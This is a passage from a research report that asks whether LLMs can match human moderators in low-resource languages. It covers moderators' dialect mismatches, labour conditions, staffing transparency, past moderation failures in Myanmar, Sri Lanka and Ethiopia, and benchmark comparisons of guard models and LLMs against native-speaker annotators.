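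Mismatches between moderators' dialects and the posts they review came up repeatedly. In Tunisia and Morocco, outsourcing firms such as Teleperformance hire Arabic speakers and give them posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian may have to judge a video from the Gulf. CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) includes interviews with six current and former moderators, one of whom attributed most errors to moderators not understanding the language.

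TikTok also applies some rules differently by region. At the time of the interviews, a moderator had to remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but could leave up the same video from Tunisia. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied where. An LLM could probably keep track of these rules better than a tired person, if it were given the video's origin.

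Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili, although Tanzania has more Swahili speakers. Elswah and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficult visa and immigration rules. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a friendly greeting for a comment on someone's sexuality. Moderators working for Meta also had to review English posts from countries as far away as Norway. The Mozilla Foundation interviewed former TikTok moderators for its research on Kenya's 2022 election and concluded that moderation there lacked the context and resources to deal with election disinformation.

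Tamil posts may not reach a Tamil reader. In CDT's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), policy staff at US companies say that software sometimes translates a post into English and the reviewer never learns the original language. When these companies hire Tamil speakers, they don't always give them Tamil posts. One policy employee said a South Asian post could go to a reviewer in Europe, the Middle East or Africa because the company wanted reviewers everywhere to apply the rules consistently.

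A translation that loses a caste slur misleads a moderator just as it would a classifier. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in translated Mandarin posts differently from native speakers. Mandarin has far more text for training translation systems than Tamil does, so the problem is probably worse in Tamil.

One major social media company brought in moderators who speak Indigenous languages, including Quechua, only a few years ago. Elswah and colleagues couldn't establish who had handled Quechua posts before then. The moderators worked from a policy that the company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some recalled leaving up harmful posts because the key term had no Spanish equivalent and no rule clearly covered it. The moderators also had to judge posts in several varieties of Quechua, some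 very different from one another, with no settled spelling.

By the time of CDT's interviews, companies had already started using automated systems, including LLMs, for Quechua. One company representative described machine-translating Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Many of the linguists and developers CDT consulted were surprised, because they didn't think the technology was ready. A new LLM for Quechua might therefore replace an older automated system more often than it replaces a person.

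Closer review is possible, at least on a small scale. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, hires moderators from each country it serves, so Rwandans review Rwandan posts. Software removes spam, insults and posts that many users have reported, and a person then makes the final decision on the reported posts. Digital rights activists praised the results. Elswah doubts that much larger platforms could easily copy the approach, partly because of its cost.

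### What users experience

About two-thirds of the people CDT surveyed had reported a post to a platform. Among Swahili users who had done so, 46% said the platform took action. Tamil users had less success. About 63% of those who had reported a post said it didn't help and the content stayed up.

One Tamil journalist told CDT that they had reported death threats to a platform, which replied that it had found no violation. When the journalist posted a screenshot of some of the abuse, the platform removed the screenshot.

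A personal contact at a platform can get a report handled much faster. A Tanzanian content creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that was impersonating a relative. After a month without result, the creator emailed someone at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours. Meta evidently could deal with the account, but its ordinary reporting system hadn't led to a decision.

*Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) reanalysed the Quechua survey by gender. When users described what they had reported, 27.5% of women mentioned sexual content or harassment, compared with 4.5% of men. Thakur concludes that both human and automated moderation fail to protect women who post in Quechua. Weak moderation can therefore harm some speakers of a language more than others.

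The removal figures in the table are not error rates, because users may not know why a platform acted and some of the removals were probably correct. About two-thirds of Tamil users who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence them. Swahili users more often accepted that they had broken a rule. Their low removal rate could equally reflect careful moderation or platforms rarely checking Swahili posts.

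### Speed, scores and error rates

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or risk losing income. A moderator who reviews 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift with one hour of breaks has about 25 seconds for each. In that time, the Kenyan moderator in the earlier example would have to judge the *madoadoa* post and read the comments beneath it. Some moderators watched only a fraction of a video or sped it up.

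These quotas may be higher than the norm. Elswah and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Facebook's outsourced workforce of more than 15,000 people reviewed about 3 million posts a day, or roughly 200 each. A TikTok moderator in the Maghreb reported reviewing about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each decision. Even at the slower pace, moderators have little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. An LLM can read the whole comment thread in seconds, which is an advantage if it understands the language.

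CDT's studies describe many mistakes but don't measure how often moderators make them. Contractors score each moderator's accuracy, but those scores depend on who checks the decisions. A former moderator told Elswah that when a Tanzanian post confused the Kenyan team, they asked the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. If the moderator and the analyst misread a post the same way, the contractor would count the decision as correct.

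This could also distort a comparison with an LLM. Companies use moderators' decisions to train automated systems, so a model could learn Kenyan moderators' misreadings of Tanzanian Swahili. If the company then tested the model against more decisions by the same team, it would count those repeated mistakes as correct. Because agreement between the model and the moderators wouldn't show that either was right, a fair test would have Tanzanian speakers judge a sample of posts without seeing the moderators' or the model's decisions.

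At least one investigation found that human moderators and software had missed the same material. In 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, identified 445 public Facebook profiles that shared content linked to al-Shabaab and another extremist group in East Africa. Hiiraan Online's *Facebook fails to detect East Africa extremist content, study finds* reports that one of the researchers blamed serious lapses by both AI and human moderators. The finding is little guide to how often either makes mistakes, because the researchers looked for posts that had stayed up.

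### Moderator numbers by language

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish their moderator numbers for each official EU language. These languages include Maltese and Irish, which Joshi and colleagues put in the same low-resource class as Swahili. *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, by Checkstep, which sells moderation software, explains that platforms must report on both however little content they have in them.

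The reports are still unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' first reports in a new standard format, for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of their data. According to Checkstep, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. YouTube reported an implausible 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents, so figures for moderators per user could be misleading.

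*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers on six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. On some of the smaller platforms, including X, millions of people in the EU post in languages that have no moderators. For the same volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X.

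The Media Leader reported that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, even though Italian posts were 78 times more common. YouTube had proportionally more moderators for most of the languages it covered than for English. Differences this large between platforms suggest that thin staffing is partly a choice. Even a language with moderators may get little review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation (2026)* estimated that Twitter's staff in 2023 could review only about 1% of hateful posts in Spanish and 25% in German.

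Spanish and German are among the best-resourced languages. The EU's duty to publish moderator headcounts doesn't cover Swahili, Tamil, Quechua or most other low-resource languages, so platforms can cut review in them without disclosing it. A useful headcount would also need more detail than the EU asks for, because ten Arabic moderators might include nobody who understands Moroccan Arabic, and ten Swahili moderators might all be Kenyan.

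The EU also requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language, but it doesn't require equivalent figures for human moderators. A platform could therefore comply for Maltese without giving outsiders enough information to compare its software with the people it might replace.

### Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

The most serious consequences of weak review have come during ethnic and religious violence. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled Myanmar amid violence and extreme hatred online. The UN later found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading hate against them. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the digital rights network APC, blames this on Facebook's failure to invest in people who understood the language and local context. In 2018, Reuters found at least 1,000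 Burmese posts on Facebook attacking Rohingya or other Muslims.

In Sri Lanka that year, anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook before and during riots that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. Local groups had complained that Facebook largely ignored their reports. Facebook hired a consultancy to investigate, which later found that the company had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language.

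These cases are the strongest argument for using an imperfect model where the alternative is almost no review. Two people could have read only a tiny share of Sinhala posts, and a model that recognised only the most obvious calls for violence might have found many that they never saw. But somebody would still have had to check its decisions and act quickly on the most dangerous posts.

Such posts can also stay up because a company chooses not to act on them, a problem that better detection wouldn't solve. APC cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation in India, which found that Meta had been reluctant to apply its hate-speech rules to several politicians from the ruling party.

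Facebook had some Ethiopian reviewers during Ethiopia's civil war, which killed an estimated 600,000 people between 2020 and 2022. Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed one of its moderators, an Ethiopian whom the article calls Wabe. In January 2022, Facebook's system sent Wabe a livestream of a massacre, and he recognised some of the victims as people he had grown up with.

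Elswah and colleagues include the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, among the conflicts in which moderation failures contributed to violence. Wabe's account shows that having a reviewer with local knowledge isn't enough, because the people in the video were already being killed by the time it reached Wabe. The account doesn't establish how many reviewers Facebook had for each Ethiopian language or what they missed.

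### Pay, trauma and what moderators want

Wabe asked his supervisor for a five-minute break after watching the video, and she refused. He earned less than two dollars an hour. Many of his former colleagues now have post-traumatic stress disorder, he told Hellerstein, and he has had thoughts of suicide himself. Sparing people this work is one of the better arguments for automation.

Other moderators described similar conditions. At one Kenyan workplace, moderators had one hour for lunch, toilet visits and recovering from disturbing videos. Some couldn't tell their families what they did, and one told others the job was "IT agent". In the Maghreb, contractors paid moderators the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, with a possible $100 bonus for meeting targets.

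Many people took these jobs without knowing what they involved. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* describes advertisements for call-centre agents who spoke languages such as Zulu and Hausa. Some of the moderators Elswah interviewed had expected to create content, not review it. They learned about the work in training, but the examples there were much milder than the videos they later had to watch.

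The moderators have publicly demanded better jobs, not an end to the work. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators in Kenya announced a drive to form a union to stop companies from exploiting them. More than 180 are suing Meta for $1.6 billion over pay, working conditions and what they call unfair dismissal. They lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Meta, and they say Majorel, which took over the contract, refused to hire them. Court-ordered mediation collapsed in October 2023.

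Some wanted to leave but needed the income. A former moderator in Kenya told Elswah that the pay was "a bit good" and that other work was hard to find. Moderators in the Maghreb told CDT that they would have stayed with better pay, better psychological support and more time away from work. High turnover makes review worse because new moderators need time to learn the rules, so better conditions could improve accuracy as well as protect the workers.

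Automation could spare moderators the most graphic videos while leaving decisions about threats and slurs to people who understand the language. Software often doesn't need to understand Amharic to recognise a beheading. A post like *Tuondoe madoadoa* contains nothing graphic, but judging it requires someone who knows its history. Training the software can expose other workers to the same material, though, because someone has to label the examples. Elswah and colleagues found that contractors increasingly assign moderators to labelling. When Sama gave up content moderation in 2023, it kept its data-labelling business, with Meta among its clients.

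## Accuracy against native speakers on test sets

The first premise in the argument for replacement is that a model labels posts at least as accurately as the moderators it would replace. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing models with native-speaker annotators. Some tests use short cases written for the purpose, and others use real posts that annotators have labelled.

### Same words, different purpose

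A functional test is a set of short cases that check one skill. HateCheck, an English collection that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains the sentences "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." The first is harmless and the second is an insult, but both contain "queer", so a system that classifies by that word alone will get one of them wrong. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems in the original HateCheck study labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracy between about 18% and 40%.

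Test writers usually produce cases from templates. One Indonesian template from Ng and colleagues means "We will keep attacking you ... until you leave", with a gap for the name of a group. Filling the gap with different names shows whether a system protects Muslims as well as it protects ethnic Chinese people. But cases from one template are near copies, so a system that misreads the template may get all of them wrong. A researcher therefore learns less from a thousand such cases than from a thousand different posts.

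### Implicit hate in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and its multilingual successor to test five systems that anyone can run. For each language, they took about 140 cases of implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The *madoadoa* post would belong in this group. They compared the implicit hate cases with several hundred harmless cases that resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

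The simplest of the five systems was a list of offensive words, and the next simplest was a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages. The other three were guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

Native speakers had already labelled the same cases for the creators of the test sets, and their individual balanced accuracy served as the standard. A system fell short if its AUC was reliably lower. To check reliability, Sabadin and colleagues recalculated the difference 2,000 times on random samples of the templates, and counted a shortfall only when the 95% interval lay entirely on the annotators' side. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short, by between 6 and 55 points. These are the scores for seven of the languages:

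| Language | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

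In romanised Hindi, all three guard models were barely better than guessing. The word list, which is not in the table, did no better than guessing in any language.

Larger guard models performed better in most languages. Outside Arabic and romanised Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. It rose by only four points in Arabic and did not rise in romanised Hindi.

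The failure in Hindi may be due to the script, since the test uses Latin letters and the software that translated most of PolyGuard's training examples normally writes Hindi in Devanagari. The failure in Arabic has no such obvious cause. A shortage of text can't explain it, because Arabic is a high-resource language that PolyGuard's training data covered.

Three of the four combinations of guard model and language that did not fall short were in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The guard models met the human standard in French largely because it was so low. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the five-point difference was slightly too uncertain to count as a shortfall.

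Balanced accuracy at the threshold each model actually used gives a less favourable picture than AUC, especially for PolyGuard:

| Model and language | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 58% |
| PolyGuard, romanised Hindi | 56.7% | 40.0% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 83% |
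| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 52% |

In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless cases and 23% of the hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged most of the hateful cases but also more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. A platform that used PolyGuard to remove posts automatically would take down many posts in which Arabic speakers object to hate.

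The guard models are usually used to screen chatbot conversations. Sabadin and colleagues tested them outside that use, entering each case as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. A general-purpose LLM with a written hate-speech policy might do better, but the team didn't test any leading commercial LLM. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the sense that Swahili or Quechua is, so the results may understate the problem in languages like those. HateCheck has been public since 2021, and any system that was trained on it would have an advantage.

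The authors have an interest in the result. Two of them founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They argue in the paper that systems should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, an approach Tuteliq works on. But they published their code and each system's output on every case, so other researchers can check the numbers.

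### Threats, negation and counter-speech

The strongest models did much better on the test that Ng and colleagues built for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Parts of this test are easier, because it includes open threats and slurs as well as implicit hate. Translators adapted 655 English templates for each language with help from LLMs, and native speakers labelled 16,415 of the resulting cases. The team kept 13,579 after dropping disputed and unnatural ones.

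The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the 12 models, before any fine-tuning. The Tamil scores come from an earlier test for Singapore that uses the same templates.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 | 68.0 |
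| Qwen | 73.9 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| Pangea | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 56.8 |

OpenAI's o3 came first in every language. It beat Pangea by about 14 points in Vietnamese and 29 in both Tagalog and Tamil, so the choice of model matters a great deal. o3 is now an old model, and current ones may well score higher.

The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the hardest language, but its introduction names Vietnamese. Of the four languages tested, eight of the 12 models scored lowest in Tagalog, and the four strongest models scored lowest in Thai. Ten of the 12 scored highest in Vietnamese.

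Whether a score in the 60s or 70s is good depends on how F1 is calculated. About two-thirds of the cases generated from the templates are hateful, so if F1 covers only the hateful label, a system that flagged everything would score about 80, higher than most of the open models. If F1 averages the hateful and harmless labels, the same system would score about 40, and the open models would look respectable. The scores also can't show how o3 compares with an annotator, because the test includes only cases the labellers agreed on, so every labeller would score 100.

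Results for individual skills are more informative than the averages. Most models recognised direct threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on counter-speech, which quotes or mentions a hateful statement to condemn it. They also did poorly on negation, where a sentence contains a hateful claim and denies it. Fine-tuning improved the counter-speech scores, but several families of models still did worse than chance, which means their errors were systematic. Ng and colleagues think that hateful words in the quotation lead the models to flag the whole sentence. The small Qwen3Guard made the same mistake in Sabadin and colleagues' test, flagging about 65% of counter-speech.

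In the Kenyan town, this mistake would affect a resident who replied, "Nobody should call our neighbours *madoadoa*". If the platform had just taught its model that *madoadoa* can be hateful, it might remove the reply along with the original post.

Ng and colleagues also had an LLM write 19,802 more colloquial cases. On these, o3's F1 was about eight points lower in Indonesian and Tagalog and three points lower in Thai and Vietnamese. Some of that drop probably comes from faulty cases, since native speakers found only 72% of a sample acceptable. Before fine-tuning, average F1 on these cases was 70 to 78 for hate based on religion or ethnicity, but often below 60 for hate based on disability or HIV. A model may therefore protect religious minorities fairly well but do little for disabled people who speak the same language.

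### A few thousand local labels

Two sets of results suggest that local labels still make a large difference, at least for the models researchers have tested, although optimists expect LLMs to help most where labelled posts are scarce.

Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on nearly 44,000 labelled social media posts, with at most 5,000 from any one dataset. All nine improved in Vietnamese and Tamil, and eight improved in Tagalog, where Sealion rose from 58 to 74. Gemma reached 88.7 in Vietnamese and 82.3 in Thai, both slightly higher than the scores of o3, which was not fine-tuned.

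The same training made six of the nine models worse in Indonesian, in one case by ten points, and seven worse in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suspect that the Indonesian data had too few hateful posts (1,457 out of 5,000). The Mandarin test includes disguised spellings that the training posts may have lacked. A platform would need test cases in every language to notice such losses, even if it had fine-tuned the model to improve only one language.

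In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with LLMs in 15 African languages. They collected tweets from 2012 to 2023, mostly by keyword search, and trained native speakers to label each one as hateful, abusive or neutral. Abusive tweets are offensive but don't attack someone for belonging to a group. The best fine-tuned model, a version of AfroXLMR, averaged an F1 of 78.2. AfroXLMR is a fairly small model with extra training on African languages. GPT-4o, the best LLM, averaged 61.9 with instructions alone and 70.8 when the prompt also contained 20 labelled examples.

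The next table shows one run of each model, with 20 examples for GPT-4o. Overall F1 is the average of the scores for the three labels.

| Language | AfroXLMR, overall | GPT-4o, overall | AfroXLMR, hate only | GPT-4o, hate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| Zulu | 84.3 | 70.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Hausa | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Amharic | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
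| Tigrinya | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Algerian Arabic | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Somali | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Yoruba | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |

AfroXLMR did better overall than GPT-4o in 12 of the 15 languages, and GPT-4o did better in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yoruba. The Yoruba dataset contained only 150 hateful tweets, too few for AfroXLMR to learn the label. GPT-4o was far better at finding them, though its F1 of 53 is still poor. This gives the optimists' argument some support, but AfroXLMR beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in Hausa, which had only 343 hateful tweets.

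The LLMs also benefited from labeled examples. Putting five in the prompt raised GPT-4o's average by about six points and that of Gemma 2 27B, an open model, by about 20. Preparing a handful of good examples takes little work, but someone who reads the language has to choose and label them.

GPT-4o and the open models in this comparison are now outdated, so the gap between them and AfroXLMR may have closed or reversed. The tweets are also unrepresentative, because keyword searches favour posts with recognisable words and, in several languages, annotators first picked out tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive. This selection should make the task easier than moderating an ordinary feed. Muhammad and colleagues state that nobody should use models built on their data for automated removal, and they want native or near-native speakers to remain involved because of the high risk of false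 positives.

### Labels that change with the prompt or the translation

A moderator has to be consistent as well as accurate. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 LLMs on 5,000 Bangla (Bengali) comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. They told each model that it was an annotator with an identity such as "female" or "journalist", then switched the identity to its opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its labels by about 22% when "female" became "not female", and by 31% for "journalist". The largest DeepSeek model in the study changed its labels by about 2% in both cases. Evidently only some models are as unstable as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a buyer can test for this.

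Accuracy was also poor. The models had to choose from six labels, one for comments that weren't hateful and five for kinds of harm, and nearly all the F1 scores were below 0.48. No model met the criteria for a "human-like" annotator, which included an F1 of at least 0.85.

These scores probably understate the models' accuracy, because the labels overlap. One commenter demanded that a man named Papon be "beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB", the national cricket board. The annotators chose "violence", but "offensive" or "harmful" would also be reasonable. F1 rose when Hasan and colleagues reduced the number of labels, and it rose most when they dropped "offensive". A platform that only has to decide whether to remove the comment might not care which of these labels a model picks. Llama 3.3 had an F1 of about 0.44, but its chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was about 0.75.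 This can happen when a model handles the common labels well and the rare ones badly.

The standard of 0.85 is also hard to interpret. Hasan and colleagues based their thresholds on a study in which 55 people labelled 100 comments, but they don't report how those people scored, so a typical annotator might not have met the standard either. All 17 models, including o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now outdated.

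Most of the models wrote reasons that closely resembled the annotators' reasons, even when they chose the wrong label. The paper acknowledges that the similarity measures tend to score almost everything highly, so this is weak evidence that the models' reasons were good, but it illustrates how a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong decision.

Another way to test consistency is to translate a post and see whether its label changes. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) did this for Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers. Five LLMs each labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated them into English and labelled the translations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each changed between 16% and 18% of their labels. Two small open models changed more, with 27% for Llama 3.1 and 32% for Qwen 2.5.

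Kara-Isitt and colleagues were most concerned about posts that a model labelled normal in Urdu but flagged in English. These made up 2.4% of posts for GPT-4o and 9.9% for Qwen 2.5. Most of GPT-4o's label changes were therefore of other kinds, such as a switch from hateful to offensive, which might not affect what a platform does with a post.

The researchers interpret the missed posts as a failure of safety behaviour in Urdu script rather than of comprehension, but their data can't distinguish between the two. Translation also adds errors. When they retested 125 posts with two independent translation systems, the two English versions of a post received the same label only 77% to 86% of the time. A translation can also make a mild post sound harsher, in which case the Urdu label would be the correct one. The study is good evidence that the label depends on the language in which the model reads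 a post, but it doesn't establish how often the models were wrong in Urdu.

### Evidence on newer models

GPT-5.1 is the newest LLM in any of these comparisons. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* compared its labels with those of native speakers on real tweets in eight languages. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate but also flagged so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low. Hate is rare among real tweets, so this result isn't directly comparable with scores on test sets where a large share of the cases are hateful. The systems in the study did worst in the non-European languages.

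Progress on other tasks gives some reason to expect better results in African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes tests of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 on seven general tasks in 14 African languages. Both models did relatively well, though always better in English. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. But sorting by topic is much easier than moderation. A model could correctly classify *Tuondoe madoadoa kabla ya uchaguzi* as politics because it mentions an election, and still miss the threat.

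### When annotators disagree

In several languages, the people who labelled the test posts often disagreed. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) went back to the individual labels for the African tweets and counted how often all of a tweet's annotators agreed.

| Language | Annotators per tweet | Tweets with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 4 | 36% |
| Tigrinya | 4 | 45% |
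| Amharic | 3 | 53% |
| Xhosa | 3 | 61% |
| Hausa | 3 | 76% |
| Zulu | 3 | 81% |
| Igbo | 3 | 81% |

Full agreement is harder to reach with four people than with three, which explains some of the difference. Muhammad and colleagues think agreement was high in Hausa and Zulu partly because annotators had already picked out the more clearly abusive tweets.

When annotators disagreed, the majority decided the label, which limits how well even a good annotator can score. In Xhosa, three people labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 61% of tweets. On the other 39%, at most two of the three can have matched the final label. The average annotator therefore agreed with the final labels on at most 61 + 39 × 2/3 = 87% of tweets. The equivalent figure for Hausa is 92%. These figures measure accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores above. A model with 95% accuracy in Xhosa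 would match the majority label more often than the average annotator did, and further gains might show only that it had learned the three annotators' habits.

In Somali, Tigrinya, Amharic, Oromo and Yoruba, some tweets ended in a two-two tie between annotators, which the team broke by giving "hate" priority. If two annotators called a tweet hateful and two called it merely abusive, a model that answered "abusive" would be marked wrong, even though half the annotators agreed with it. With some labels decided this way, the two-point gap between AfroXLMR and GPT-4o in Somali is too small to mean much.

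Majority votes can also discard the best-informed opinion. Suppose three Swahili speakers label the *madoadoa* post. Two grew up far from the violence of 2007–08 and read the post as a remark about litter, while the third lived through the violence and recognises a threat. The official label would be "harmless", and a model that flagged the threat would be marked wrong. Belay and colleagues distinguish disagreement like this, which comes from people's backgrounds, from disagreement caused by vague guidelines or ambiguous text. Better guidelines would reduce the second kind but not necessarily the first.

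Their solution is to group annotators who tend to agree, train a model to predict each group's labels, and combine the predictions. For hate speech, the best version averaged an F1 of 73.9 across 13 languages, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels. The improvement is probably smaller than it appears, because the majority-label model did strangely badly in some languages. It scored 21 in Zulu, where Muhammad and colleagues got about 85 from the same kind of model, also trained on majority labels. The method could still be useful to a platform, which could send a post to a person when the groups' predicted labels differ.

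The guard models mostly could not tell implicit hate from harmless text that resembles it, and disagreement among annotators can't explain the worst results. Individual annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the Arabic cases and 0.92 on the romanised Hindi ones, so most native speakers could make the distinction.

Comparing models with commercial moderators matters most for deciding whether to replace them, but none of these studies gave moderators the same cases. A moderator would have to score 27 points below the annotators on the Arabic test to do no better than PolyGuard's AUC. That seems unlikely for someone who speaks the dialect and has time to think, but more plausible for someone who has 25 seconds and a machine translation. A platform could find out by giving its own reviewers the test before replacing them.

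## Errors about local meaning and culture

The second premise is that a model interprets local meaning as well as the people it would replace. A model can misread a sentence, as the guard models did when they flagged quotations that condemn hate. It can also read a sentence correctly but lack a fact that the meaning depends on. *Tuondoe madoadoa kabla ya uchaguzi* is grammatically simple, but a model that translates it perfectly will still leave it up unless it has information about what people meant by "spots" in 2007–08.

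One way to tell these failures apart is to add the missing fact to the prompt and ask again. If the model now judges the post correctly, it lacked knowledge, and a platform can fix that with a note in the prompt. If it is still wrong, the fault is in how it reads or reasons, and more notes won't help much.

Both failures can occur in one post. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to provide texts they found insensitive and explain why, then tested GPT-4 on those texts. One text called Indigenous people *upojati* ("sub-nation"), a term many of them find offensive, and aimed a romanised abbreviation of a Bengali obscenity at Indigenous women. GPT-4 flagged *upojati* and suggested a better term, but it missed the obscenity even when given the community's explanations. Recognising the obscenity requires some familiarity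 with internet slang but no knowledge of Bangladeshi history.

### What a reader has to know

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Disney cartoon in which a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads the rats out of the city of Knin and into a tractor. The video never names Serbs. To understand it, a viewer has to know that the singer of Thompson, a band famous for an anti-Serb war song, comes from Čavoglave. The viewer also has to know that Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 and that some of the Serbs who fled left on tractors. The Oversight Board concluded in its *Knin cartoon* decision that the video compared Serbs to rats and celebrated their expulsion.

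A model might recognise "rats" as an insult without knowing whom it targets. Models seem to recognise insults more easily when they work in any language. In an example from *X-MuTeST* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the words that make a post hateful, LLMs picked out "dog" but missed two other terms that people had marked.

Some words change meaning from place to place. *Shoga*, for example, means a friend in Tanzania but usually means a gay person in Kenya. English slang also varies by place. *Far Out* (2026), a test of language models on Australian and Indian English slang, includes "maggot bag", an Australian name for a meat pie that a reviewer in Nairobi could easily take for an insult.

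Words also change meaning over time. In early 2025, a Facebook user dismissed a statement by Kenya's former deputy president, Rigathi Gachagua, as meant for *tugeges*. The word comes from Kikuyu, the language of Kenya's largest ethnic group, and describes people so confused that they stare blankly. Meta had added it to its slur list for Swahili markets a year earlier, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu". Software removed the comment, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal.

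For the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, experts explained that a word on Meta's slur list had been widely used about Kikuyu voters in 2022 and had since also come to mean anyone who follows a politician blindly. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. Kenyan opinion was divided. In 2024 the country's social cohesion agency had warned that the word dehumanises people, but did not treat it as hate speech.

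Meta's software searched for listed words, so the case isn't direct evidence about LLMs. But an LLM given the same list and definition in its instructions could well have made the same decision.

The comment was also a joke, and a Kenyan nonprofit described it to the Board as satire. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a research survey, lists misunderstood sarcasm and humour as a possible cause of wrongful flags. The Knin cartoon shows the opposite risk, that a reviewer will see only a children's parody and miss the hatred in it.

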